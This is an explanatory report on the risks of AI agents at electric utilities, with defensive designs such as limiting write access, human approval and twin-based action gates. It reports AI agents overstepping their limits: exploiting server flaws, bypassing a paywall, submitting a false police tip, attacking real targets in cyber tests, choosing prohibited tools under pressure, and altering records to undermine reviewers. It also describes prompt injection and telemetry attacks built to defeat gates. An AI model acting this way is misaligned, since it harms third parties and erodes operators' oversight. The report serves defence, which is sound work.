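Frenos, a cybersecurity company, gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps of an attack that would reach a specified objective. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports the results of 2,520 attempts at complete plans. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time, while three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier succeeded only 18% to 32% of the time. The best foreign open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, reached 36%, and the best US open-weight model reached 5%. Frenos tested only planning, so a model that did well may still fail to carry out its plan, and even success in a simulation may not carry over to a defended network.

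Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check why some frontier models did much worse than others. It also used a simple setup to guide them, and its chief technology officer, Harry Thomas, said a more capable setup could have improved their results. Frenos did not run the plans on any equipment.

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested models on 81 tasks involving digital substations, where relays and other devices communicate over a computer network. In 60 tasks, the models analyzed configuration files or recorded network traffic. In the other 21, they interacted with software that imitated a substation device, and some of these tasks required changing the simulated device's state.

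The models succeeded far more often with specialized tools. GPT-5.1 completed 60% of the interactive tasks with ordinary command-line tools and 98% with tools designed for substation protocols. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, improved from 26% to 82%. A utility that connects an agent to its equipment has to provide this kind of specialized tool, so an attacker who hijacked the agent would have it too. Keppler and colleagues caution that their software did not reproduce the manufacturers' own firmware, so attacks on real relays could be harder.

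In *GridStratLLM*, Kellerer and Hagenmeyer (2026) of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology had four models plan attacks on a laboratory version of a solar plant, a wind plant and a battery plant, using real industrial controllers. Attack software then altered readings or control values passing between the plants and their SCADA system. Of the 436 attacks, 212 used more than one attacking program. The researchers reported that attacks planned by Claude Sonnet 4.6 had their intended impact 78% of the time in one session and 85% in another. The figure was 53% for MiniMax M2.5, 39% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

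"Impact" is a misleading word for this measure, because an attack could count as a success without damaging equipment or interrupting any power. Another language model compared a few seconds of data from before and during each attack, and counted a success if at least one signal showed signs of alteration. The attacker also started inside the network with expert knowledge of its layout and signals, which a real intruder would have to obtain.

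Two network monitoring products detected about a third of the attackers' connections. In each of the two sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, they flagged about 7 of 23. Even at that rate, an operator may need only one alarm to start an investigation. The detection rate matters less than whether anyone at a small solar or battery site would see the alarm and respond in time.

The British government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can complete whole attacks on simulated networks, called cyber ranges. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of these attacks, one with 32 steps on a corporate network and one with 7 steps on an industrial control system. Performance across seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 kept improving as the researchers allowed more computing time.

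In spring 2026, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the industrial range, called Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed the corporate range in 6 of 10. In both cases it started with access to a small network that nobody was defending.

The hardest range came later in the year. It was a better-protected network, and the AI Security Institute had not deliberately planted a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes at an estimated cost of $50.

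The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as an enterprise network, so despite its name it does not simulate a power grid. At a utility, an intruder who got that far into the enterprise network could often reach a trading agent without entering the control network.

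Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from a benchmark in which models must find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14% to 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

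Safeguards on commercial models give utilities some protection, but attackers can remove safeguards from open-weight models. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models lagged the most advanced models by 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests and that the gap had since narrowed. It cautioned that open-weight models might not match the latest jumps in ability as quickly.

Attackers who get into a control network still have to know which change would cause lasting harm. Help Net Security treats this process knowledge as the main remaining barrier to wrecking an industrial plant, and AI is lowering it. The security company Kaspersky warns that industrial firms are giving public AI models details of their control problems, and expects attackers to eventually benefit from the knowledge that builds up in those models. A utility's own agent could help attackers more directly, because it may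 already have the network model, the equipment manuals and permission to send commands. An attacker who hijacked it would need much less expertise than the groups that cut off power in Ukraine.

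## Limiting what an agent may do, and human approval

An attacker who hijacks an agent gains only the authority the agent already has, so a utility can limit the damage by withholding write access. This works whatever method the attacker uses, but it makes the agent less useful to the utility.

### The argument for withholding write access

The argument has four premises:

1. Anyone who can write text that an agent reads can sometimes steer what it does.
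2. Agents sometimes exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them.
3. Some actions on a grid cause harm that nobody can undo.
4. No current way of training or instructing a model makes these failures rare enough to accept where the harm would be permanent.

It follows that an agent should not be able to take such actions on its own.

The injection tests described earlier support the claim about text, but the claim about harm needs some qualification because reversing a command does not always reverse its effect. If an agent curtails a solar park by mistake, an operator can restore the output within minutes, and the utility loses only the sales. A battery that discharges at the wrong time may need hours to recharge. A bid is binding once the market accepts it. A wrong relay setting might do nothing for months and then let a fault destroy a transformer. Closing a breaker on a line where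 a crew is working could kill someone.

The argument therefore doesn't rule out all write access. It gives little reason to stop an agent from texting customers or making small, temporary changes to a battery's output. The premise about training is also the most likely to become false, because models are getting better at resisting injection.

### Overreach without an attacker

Much of the recent evidence that agents exceed their authority unprompted comes from Anthropic, which makes them. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that, on real websites, the company's Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government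 agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the tip in July while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it wrote in a police tip line form that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam.

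Anthropic's instructions had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying anything or making destructive submissions, but they did not cover ordinary forms. A list of prohibited actions for a grid agent would probably have similar gaps, because whoever writes it would have to foresee every harmful command. A short list of permitted tools is safer, since an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have.

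Even a list of permitted tools is an incomplete barrier if one of them is as general as a web browser. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* reports that Claude got past a paywall on vote counts from Georgia by requesting an access token, which nobody had authorized it to do. A grid agent with a browser might likewise find a vendor's control page that the agent's designers never meant it to use. Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

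More serious cases arose in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 test runs (21%). Britain's AI Security Institute had asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In an assessment of other cyber test incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, and Mythos 5 still attacked. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack. That is reasonable for an agent that prepares bids, but less reassuring for a utility that uses an agent to test its own defences.

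These incidents don't show how often overreach happens or what triggers it. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) studied one possible trigger, pressure to finish a task. It ran 979 scenarios under each of six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources, for a total of 5,874 tests. In every scenario, the agent could complete its task with a safe tool or a harmful one. Its instructions explicitly prohibited the harmful tool and explained the damage it would do.

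The researchers then made the safe tool fail every time. The error message showed that the fault was in the tool's software, so the agent could not fix it by changing its request. The agent received up to twelve further messages, each more insistent than the last and some from more senior people. The test ended when the agent used the prohibited tool or the messages ran out.

The benchmark measures how readily a model chooses the harmful tool. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0%, the highest of the models featured in the results, and OpenAI's o3 scored the lowest. When the researchers gave the harmful tools innocent-sounding names, the score for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the tools did the same thing and carried the same warnings.

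These figures overstate the risk in everyday work, because the agents could finish their tasks only by breaking the rule. The models date from 2025, and none of the scenarios involved a grid. But a similar situation could easily arise at Tarn Valley Electric, the fictional utility. Suppose the bidding tool fails five minutes before the day-ahead market closes, a manager sends increasingly urgent messages, and the agent has another tool, called "direct submission", that skips the limit on quantities. If the utility doesn't give the agent that tool, it doesn't have to rely on the model not to use it.

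### Speed, staffing and lost benefit

Grid conditions can change faster than a person can approve a response, which is a good reason to automate the response but usually not to give it to a language model. Relays act in a fraction of a second and generators' automatic controls within seconds, whereas an agent has to read its inputs, call a tool and wait for the result. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of OT. For slightly slower problems, a fixed rule is often enough. For example, a small controller at a Tarn Valley solar park could hold output at 60 megawatts whenever breaker positions show that one of the park's two lines is out. When an outage is planned a day ahead, an operator has hours to approve a response.

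The objection is stronger after a storm, when operators have to reconnect customers through the lines that still work. Suppose an agent can produce a switching plan immediately, and an operator needs four minutes to check it while 5,000 customers wait. The check adds 20,000 customer-minutes of outage, or about 333 customer-hours. A bad plan that cut off another 5,000 customers for an hour would add 5,000 customer-hours, 15 times as much. Checking would be worthwhile only if it prevented at least one such error in every 15 restorations, so a very accurate agent might do better without approval. But this calculation leaves out the crews repairing the lines. A bad plan could energize a line while they are touching it, which is a good reason to keep the check.

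Human approval takes staff time, which is a problem because utilities often want agents to relieve overworked people. If Tarn Valley's agent proposed 200 set points a day and an operator spent two minutes on each, approval would take almost seven hours. The operator could instead approve one daily ceiling for each of ten parks, which would take 20 minutes at the same pace. An ordinary controller would then choose the set points below each ceiling. Much of an agent's value also comes from reading and drafting, which need no write access. Genie, the California ISO's outage agent, is an advisory system of this kind.

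Withholding write access still has a cost, which a utility should compare with the risk of granting it. Suppose an agent with full write access would earn Tarn Valley $300,000 a year more than one that only recommends actions, while a serious incident would cost $30 million. Write access is then worthwhile only if it adds less than one percentage point to the annual chance of an incident. A utility can't easily confirm a rate that low from experience. By a common statistical rule of thumb, it would need about 300 years of operation without an incident to rule out an annual rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Three hundred utilities could collect that evidence in a year, but only if their agents were similar and attackers did not change their methods.

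A utility that counts only its own losses may also accept too much risk. If customers bore 90% of the cost of an outage, Tarn Valley would lose only $3 million, and its break-even risk would rise from 1% a year to 10%.

The best evidence for giving agents authority comes from Xia's experiments with falsified solar telemetry, in which Claude agents caused no violations while a simple program approved every unsafe request. But the agents prevented harm by refusing requests, reducing them or asking a person, so a utility could keep that benefit by letting an agent make a conventional controller's decisions stricter but never looser. Refusal is not always safe, however. If an attacker persuaded the agent to block a battery from discharging during an evening shortage, the grid would lose power it needed.

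### Keeping the agent outside the control network

Three sets of official guidance, all voluntary, address how much access an agent should have. The December 2025 guidance on AI in OT, from CISA and its partners, advises utilities to assess whether AI suits the task before they adopt it, and to consider established technology first. Its worked example is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. This is a sensible first use because a false alarm may lead the owner to waste money replacing a part too early, but it doesn't operate any equipment.

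The guidance typically places language models on the business networks, at Levels 4 and 5 of the Purdue model, where they may work on data exported from OT. The control network should push this data out, ideally through a one-way link and an intermediate store that staff can audit. Predictive models that handle only numbers are more common at the lower levels.

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US government departments and agencies, explains how to build such a separation. Zero trust means that no user or machine gets access merely because it is already inside the network. Each request has to pass a check of identity and circumstances, and the designers assume that an attacker has already broken in somewhere. The guidance deals with OT access in general, and the "agents" it discusses are monitoring programs, but several of its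 measures suit AI agents well:

- A data diode is a one-way gateway that works in hardware, so a software error can't reverse the flow.
- A jump host is a heavily protected computer that serves as the only entrance for remote users. It can record their sessions and restrict them to certain hours.
- Just-in-time access grants a powerful permission for a short period and then withdraws it.
- Permissions for individual data points can let a program read a line's current, for example, without letting it change a relay setting in the same device.

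CISA cautions that network separation can fail because staff may configure a firewall badly or carry malware past it on a removable drive. CISA therefore advises designing each part of the control network so that its critical functions keep running without outside connections.

The guidance also treats "break-glass" accounts as essential. These emergency accounts let operators bypass normal restrictions when being locked out could endanger people or equipment. An AI agent should never be able to use them, because an emergency login is the kind of prohibited shortcut that agents took under pressure in PropensityBench.

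Changes to OT should go through engineering, safety, operational and maintenance reviews, with a full backup before and after. Tarn Valley could apply the same process to any change to its agent's tools or standing instructions, because adding one tool can increase the agent's authority as much as rewiring a control panel would, even though it takes a programmer only a few minutes.

An agent on the business network that can submit bids can affect equipment even if a data diode blocks all traffic into the control network, because accepted bids become dispatch instructions. Bidding therefore needs its own limits.

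### Which decisions need a person

In their December guidance, CISA and its partners state that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. They are referring only to physical safety, which they define as preventing harm to people and property. This clearly covers deciding whether a repaired line is safe to energize, but it does not cover choosing a price for tomorrow's solar power. Curtailing a park falls in between, since it is usually a commercial matter but may be the only way to prevent an overload. The agencies warn that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can present invented information as fact. They separately advise limiting AI's active control of OT unless a person is involved.

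The guidance on agentic AI, which NSA (2026), the US National Security Agency, announced on 30 April, covers agents in any organization. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs.
- Design and configuration risks include checking an agent's permissions only when it starts, so that it can keep using a permission that should have lapsed.
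- Behaviour risks include reaching a goal in a harmful way. An agent told to maximize a system's running time might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from connections between agents and tools. One agent may invent a result, and the next may accept it as true.
- Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a decision and nobody can tell which one caused an error.

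The agencies recommend starting with low-risk tasks and adding authority in stages, with continuous testing to decide when to expand or withdraw it. Organizations should classify each action by its likely impact and how easily they can reverse it, and require human approval for high-impact actions. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

An agent can easily break that last rule by accident. Suppose Tarn Valley requires approval for any curtailment above 5 megawatts. An agent trying to finish quickly could cut 30 megawatts in ten steps of 3 without ever asking for approval. The limit has to apply to the total curtailed over a period, and software outside the agent has to track that total.

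The guidance suggests that several agents approve moderate-risk actions and that a human also approve high-risk ones. The simulated nuclear control room described earlier gives reason to doubt the value of approval by several agents, at least when they all run the same model. The guidance relies on hypothetical scenarios rather than tests, so it is best read as cautious engineering judgement.

### Tarn Valley's agent, permission by permission

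Tarn Valley's original agent could read six channels, submit bids and curtail solar parks, all without approval. The table shows a redesign that follows the guidance. The agent moves to the business network and has its own credentials.

| Permission | Redesign | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Read outage tickets | Equipment names and dates only; a planner reads the notes | A false date |
| Read vendor manuals | Approved copies for answering staff questions; engineers enter inverter settings themselves | A misleading answer to an engineer |
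| Read weather data | Numbers only; written advisories go to staff | A false forecast |
| Read solar telemetry | A copy that the control network pushes out every minute | False or delayed readings |
| Save notes | Deleted each night unless a person keeps them | A false note that someone approves |
| Submit bids | The agent drafts them; a trader approves the day's set, and separate software enforces quantity and price limits | A plausible bad bid within the limits |
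| Curtail parks | Removed; the agent recommends a ceiling, and an operator enters it in the control system | An operator who copies a bad number |
| Change its own tools or limits | Never permitted | Staff who add permissions without a review |

Suppose an attacker changes the date on a genuine ticket, as in the earlier example, and the agent drafts a bid for 90 megawatts during a four-hour outage that limits the park to 60. In the original design, the park would have overloaded its remaining line. In the new design, even if the trader approves the bid, the local controller detects the open breaker and holds output at 60 megawatts.

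The error still costs money because Tarn Valley has to buy back 120 megawatt-hours over the four hours. If it sold them at $50 per megawatt-hour and the real-time price is $200, it loses $18,000. Under the redesign, the false ticket still goes undetected, but it causes a trading loss instead of a possible equipment failure.

The redesign also makes the agent less useful, because it can't rebid at 3 a.m. after a sudden change in the weather unless a trader is awake. If those trades proved valuable, Tarn Valley could let the agent submit very small bids without approval. With a limit of 5 megawatt-hours a night and a maximum price of $200 per megawatt-hour, a hijacked agent could spend at most $1,000 a night on purchases. The utility would also need to set a minimum price for sales.

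### When the agent stops working

CISA and its partners ask for fallback modes, in which ordinary automation or manual operation takes over from the AI. They also recommend setting performance thresholds in advance that trigger the switch. Without a threshold, staff may keep delaying the switch while the agent is failing.

The fallback has to be safe without the agent. If Tarn Valley's agent and its network connection fail, the park's controller could keep the last ceiling an operator approved. That ceiling might be 90 megawatts, which is dangerous if the controller no longer receives breaker positions and a line then goes out. A fixed fallback of 60 megawatts is safe with either line out, but on a sunny day it wastes up to 30 megawatts, or $1,500 an hour at $50 per megawatt-hour.

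A cautious fallback can disturb the grid if many sites use it at once. Suppose 100 parks buy the same control service, and a fault in the service makes each one drop from 90 megawatts to 60. The grid suddenly loses 3,000 megawatts, as much as if the battery fleet in the earlier example stopped supplying power. The parks should lower their output gradually, over 15 minutes for example, unless a local measurement shows an overload. Otherwise, an attacker might cause a disturbance just by disconnecting the service.

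People also have to be able to do the agent's work. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may weaken the manual skills operators need when the AI fails. Tarn Valley could have its traders prepare bids without the agent one day a month to reveal missing information and forgotten procedures before an emergency.

### Human approval as a safeguard

Approval works only if people reject harmful proposals and accept sound ones, which is hard because harmful proposals are rare. Suppose an agent makes 500 proposals a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, or about one every 20 days. A careful operator who wrongly rejects 2% of the sound proposals will make around 200 mistaken rejections for every harmful proposal. Colleagues will soon complain about the delays, and the operator will learn to approve proposals more readily.

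Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than the evidence justifies. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, participants who used a reliable but imperfect automated aid in a simulated flight task missed events that the aid failed to point out. They also followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring task. The participants were students, so trained operators might do better, but experienced operators are also more used to trusting a system that usually works.

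On 14 August 2003, alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without alerting the operators, who did not realize it for more than an hour. Three high-voltage lines failed in that time. Callers from outside warned of problems, but the operators took the lack of alarms on their screens as evidence that nothing was wrong. The blackout that followed cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It had several other causes, including overgrown trees, and the software was not AI. Operators who rely on an AI agent's summary of their alarms could still make the same mistake.

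Neither case involved people approving a language model's proposals. An agent might make the bias worse, because it can explain a wrong recommendation as fluently as a right one. It could also reduce the bias if it pointed out which readings disagreed. Researchers would need control-room trials to find out which happens.

Human approval adds an independent check when the operator has evidence that did not come through the agent and enough time to use it. Otherwise, the operator mostly repeats the agent's view. Whether a given operator has both depends on what has gone wrong.

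| What has gone wrong | What the operator can consult | What approval adds |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text makes the agent propose curtailing a park for no reason | The control room's own outage plan and line flows | An independent check |
| Someone has changed the date on a ticket for tomorrow | The ticket, or a phone call to the crew | A check only if the operator calls |
| Someone has changed the date on a ticket for today | Breaker positions in the EMS | An independent check |
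| Solar telemetry is false on a feeder with few other meters | A state estimate based on the same telemetry | Almost nothing |
| The records place a solar system on the wrong phase | Studies based on the same records | Almost nothing |

The two tickets show why the timing of an approval matters. When a trader approves tomorrow's bids, the crew has not yet opened the breaker, so the trader can't use the EMS to detect the false date. An operator who approves a curtailment the next day can see the breaker's actual position.

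The design of the approval screen can determine whether operators check a proposal before approving it. A poor design shows the agent's recommendation, a paragraph of reasons and a large "approve" button. It is better to show the line's flow and breaker positions directly from SCADA, next to the proposed change, and to mark any value that came from a ticket or an outside company. The operator could also enter an estimate of the right ceiling before seeing the agent's. This takes longer, so it is practical for ten ceilings a day but not for 500 proposals. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses.

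An agent can also undermine approval without an attacker's help. In case studies that Anthropic published in July 2026, agents altered records and coached a human who acted on their behalf. If Tarn Valley's agent could edit outage tickets, an operator who checked its proposal against a ticket might be relying on information the agent had written. The agent should therefore have no write access to the records, logs or screens that its reviewers use.

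Tarn Valley can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by occasionally inserting a false proposal that the software will never carry out. If they catch 18 out of 20, the detection rate is 90%, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The test errors should resemble the hard rows of the table as well as the easy ones. A reviewer who always notices a curtailment of the wrong park may still miss every case of false telemetry, which even a careful reviewer can't detect without another meter.

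The utility also has to decide what happens if nobody answers an agent's proposal. If silence counts as approval, an attacker only has to send the proposal when the operator is busy, perhaps during a storm or a flood of false alarms. Unanswered proposals should expire, leaving the local controllers and relays to protect the equipment.

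## Checking each action before it reaches the grid

Software can check every command an agent proposes, even at a rate that would overwhelm a human reviewer. A gate is a check outside the agent that must approve an action before equipment carries it out. Most gates that researchers have proposed for grid agents use a network twin, a software model of the grid that predicts what an action would do. This kind of gate examines only a command's predicted effect, while a text filter examines the wording that influenced the agent. The gate can therefore stop a dangerous command whether it came from a planted instruction or the agent's own mistake.

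### From proposal to release

Suppose two parallel lines each carry 600 amperes and can safely carry 1,000, as in the earlier N-1 example. A tampered work order leads an agent to propose opening one of them. A gate built like *TwinGridShield* would handle the proposal in four steps:

1. The agent writes a typed command, which has a fixed form. Here it consists of "open branch" and the line's identifier. The only other commands available change a generator's output, cut a share of the demand at one node, or do nothing.
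2. The gate checks that the line exists and that any values are in range. This command passes.
3. The gate applies the command to a copy of the grid's estimated state in the network twin. The twin predicts that the remaining line would carry close to 1,200 amperes.
4. The gate compares the prediction with its limits. Because 1,200 is more than 1,000, it blocks the command, reports which limit the command would break, and refers the case to an operator.

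The agent has no login for the equipment, so it can't go around the gate.

The twin uses the same linear DC model as Liu and colleagues' analysis of state estimation. It solves *p* = *A*ᵀ*BAθ* for the voltage angles *θ*, where *p* is the power entering or leaving the grid at each node, *A* records which nodes each line connects, and *B* contains the lines' electrical properties. The line flows are then *BAθ*. The gate releases a command only if the predicted state is in a safe set, where the network stays connected, every line and generator stays within its limits, and cuts in demand stay within a fixed budget.

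*TwinGridShield* proves that no released command can take the grid outside the safe set if every command passes through the gate, the equipment executes only released commands, and the twin predicts the result exactly. Engineers can arrange the first two conditions but not the third, because no model of a real grid is exact.

A gate of this kind doesn't check whether an action is useful. If Tarn Valley's agent followed a planted instruction to shut down an 80-megawatt solar park, the gate would release the command as long as other plants could replace the power, and the fictional utility would still lose $4,000 an hour.

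### Errors in the twin

*TwinGridShield* tested its gate on a 14-node network with 20 lines. A random generator, not a language model, proposed the commands. In 500 trials meant to represent attacks, the generator had an 84% chance of picking an unsafe command and did so 421 times. That rate does not measure how often an attacker could hijack a real agent. A check of the commands' form let through all 421 unsafe commands, a text filter let through 210, and the gate let through none.

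The zero mainly shows that the software follows its own rule, because the experiment used the same twin to determine which commands were unsafe and which ones the gate blocked. A second experiment was more informative because it made the real grid differ from the twin. The table gives the share of unsafe commands that the gate accepted.

| Difference between the twin and the real grid | 5% | 10% | 20% |
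|---|---|---|---|
| Demand at each node differs by up to this much | 1.94% | 4.02% | 5.63% |
| Every line's real rating is this much lower | 10.24% | 16.85% | 30.09% |

Overstated line ratings do more harm than errors in demand. Demand errors partly cancel out because some nodes use more power than the twin assumes and others use less, but every overstated rating makes the grid look safer than it is. If the twin lists a line at 1,000 amperes but it can carry only 800, the gate will release a command that puts 900 on it. Lines can carry less on hot, still days, so a twin with fixed ratings could overstate them just when air conditioners push up demand. Entering lower ratings would add a safety margin, but the gate would then block some safe commands.

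### When the gate and the agent share the same evidence

A gate often gets its grid data from the same source as the agent. In the earlier example of an overloaded line, false telemetry shows a flow of 58 megawatts when the real flow is 75 and the limit is 60. Suppose the agent proposes raising the solar park's output by 2 megawatts. The gate adds 2 to 58, finds that the result is within the limit, and approves the change, which raises the real flow to 77 megawatts.

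Xia calls this a shared-evidence failure, in which a gate approves a harmful action because it relies on the same corrupted information as the agent. The gate's agreement with the agent is therefore no evidence that the action is safe.

Xia tested gates on the simulated 123-node feeder described earlier, using 1,654 requests to let groups of two to five curtailed solar systems export more power. One simulation stood in for the real feeder and another, built from the operator's records, served as the twin, so Xia could compare each decision with what would have happened on the real feeder. A request was unsafe if it would push the voltage anywhere on the feeder more than 5% above nominal. As in the tests with wrong records, every request would bring the voltage close to that limit.

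The ordinary gate was the same conventional check, which combined a network twin with bad-data tests. It approved 3% of unsafe requests when the data was accurate, but 95% when an attacker falsified the solar telemetry without triggering those tests. Under this attack, it also approved 83% of the requests that would have raised the voltage more than 5.5% above nominal.

Two simple remedies failed. A safety margin of half a percentage point let 71% of unsafe requests through, because an attacker who knows the margin can aim just inside it. A one-point margin reduced this to 22% but blocked every safe request in the test. Asking the solar systems for fresh readings hardly helped, because the attacker could repeat the same false values.

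### Re-checking the claim with other meters

Xia's own gate uses smart meters, whose readings reach the utility separately from the solar telemetry. After the ordinary gate approves a request, Xia's gate reads four meters near the solar systems involved. It adds the voltage rise that the twin predicts to each reading and checks the result against the limit:

meter reading + predicted rise ≤ limit

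Suppose the real voltage at one meter is 4.0% above nominal, but false telemetry has lowered the estimate to 3.4%. The twin predicts that the request will add 1.3 percentage points. The ordinary gate calculates 4.7% and approves the request, while Xia's gate calculates 5.3% and refuses it.

Comparing the meter reading with the estimate would probably not be enough to catch this attack. The two differ by 0.6 points, and meters are typically off by about 0.3, so the difference could be an ordinary error.

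Xia's full gate also includes a probe meant to reveal errors in the network model. The probe carries out a quarter or half of the request and compares the measured voltage change with the predicted one. The table shows how each design performed.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, false telemetry | Unsafe requests approved, wrong phase label | Safe requests rejected, accurate data |
|---|---|---|---|
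| Ordinary gate | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| With a margin of 0.5 points | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| With a margin of 1 point | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| With a comparison of meters and estimate | 58% | 40% | 4% |
| With the probe alone | 94% | 21% | 3% |
| With the re-check alone | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| With the re-check and the probe (full gate) | 3% | 12% | 22% |

The full gate's exact figure under false telemetry was 3.1%, and none of the requests it approved would have exceeded 5.5%. The result depends on choosing the right meters. Xia's gate picks those where the twin predicts the largest rise. When Xia picked those with the highest estimated voltages, an attacker could steer the re-check away from the critical spot by lowering its estimate, and the re-check approved 15% of unsafe requests.

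### Why the estimator wasted the same readings

A utility might prefer to feed the smart meter readings into its state estimator, which already combines evidence from many sources. Xia compared this approach with the re-check, using the same four meters and tuning both gates to reject about 10% of safe requests. Under attack, the re-check approved 8.4% of unsafe requests and the estimator approved 31.9%. The re-check did worse here than in the table because this tuning made it more lenient.

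The estimator did worse because it fits one estimate to all its readings, and the solar telemetry has high leverage on this feeder. The four untampered meters undid only about a sixth of the attacker's change to the estimate. In the example, they would raise the estimate from 3.4% to 3.5%. Adding the predicted rise gives 4.8%, so the gate would still approve the request. The re-check uses the meter's reading alone, so a single untampered reading can block the request.

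Giving all the solar telemetry much less weight almost closed the gap, reducing the estimator's unsafe approvals to 10.4%. But the utility would have to know in advance which source to distrust. The estimator does better when most of the telemetry is genuine. When the attacker controlled only one aggregator's systems, the estimator with reduced weights had an unsafe approval rate about 8 percentage points lower than the re-check's.

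### What the extra safety costs

The full gate rejected 22% of safe requests, compared with 3% for the ordinary gate. After each rejection, either the solar owners lose sales or an operator has to review the request. Most of the rejected requests would have ended very close to the limit. The re-check alone rejected 56% of safe requests that would have ended within 0.25 percentage points of the limit, but only 1% of those between 0.75 and 1 point away. A utility could therefore use the extra check only for requests that the twin predicts will end near the limit, which should keep the cost low.

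Using more meters catches more attacks but also rejects more safe requests, because each additional meter might read too high. The share of unsafe requests approved fell from 19% with one meter to 3% with four and 0.2% with sixteen, while the share of safe requests rejected rose from 11% with one meter to 37% with sixteen. Reducing each meter's fixed error from 0.5% to 0.1% cut the re-check's false rejections from 36% to 9% and its unsafe approvals from 4.0% to 1.4%.

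Smart meters take minutes to return a requested reading, which is acceptable for lifting a limit on solar output but too slow for an emergency.

### Attacks designed for the gate

The attacker in those tests was trying to fool the ordinary gate. Xia then told the attacker how each gate worked and which meters it would read. This exposed a serious flaw, because the twin still used solar telemetry to predict the rise in voltage.

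Suppose the operator has limited a 100-kilowatt solar system to 20 kilowatts, and the system requests 60 more. The attacker falsely reports that the system is already producing 95. The twin adds 60, caps the total at the system's rating of 100, and predicts an increase of only 5. The meter reading is accurate, but the predicted increase is far too small. This kind of attack got 87% of unsafe requests past the full gate. The probe didn't help, because the smaller response still looked consistent with the prediction.

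Xia corrected the flaw by having the twin start from the limit the operator had set, 20 kilowatts in this example. Attacks adapted to the corrected gate got 20% of unsafe requests through, compared with 78% for the estimator that included the smart meters. Most of these were small violations, and only 1.7% of requests that would have exceeded 5.5% got through.

The 20% figure is a better guide to the gate's security than the 3.1%, because a determined attacker would study the gate. Even 20% may be too low, since Xia's attacker chose from only 18 candidate attacks for each request. The flaw also shows how hard it is to make a check independent. Xia designed the gate to avoid relying on solar telemetry, but one of its calculations still relied on it.

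Wrong phase labels remain a weakness even without an attacker. The full gate approved 12% of unsafe requests when the records placed a solar system on the wrong phase. Smart meters share the faulty phase records, so they don't provide independent evidence. The probe helped because it measured the feeder's response, but a quarter-sized probe often changed the voltage too little to distinguish a wrong label from meter error. A larger probe would be more informative but could exceed the limit. Checking the labels in the field would remove the error at its source.

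### Can the agent do the checking?

The Claude agents in Xia's experiments often checked smart meters without being told to, and they caused no violations when the attack used only false telemetry. Xia then added a note from an aggregator saying verification was not required. The note did not sway Opus 5.5, but Haiku 5.5 approved two of 29 unsafe requests in full without reading a meter. Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading twelve meters, all at the solar systems and none where the twin predicted the largest rise.

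Putting the checking procedure in the agents' instructions had mixed results. With it, no model approved an unsafe request in full under false telemetry. With wrong phase labels, violations fell from 4 to 1 for Haiku but rose from 1 to 4 for Sonnet and from 0 to 2 for Opus, out of 23 unsafe requests each. These differences could be due to chance. Xia suggests that rules simple enough to write in a prompt are cruder than the gate's statistical tests, so a model that follows them may stop using its own better judgement.

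Xia applied the full gate to decisions the agents had already made without it. The gate removed seven violations and added none. One violation remained because of a wrong phase label.

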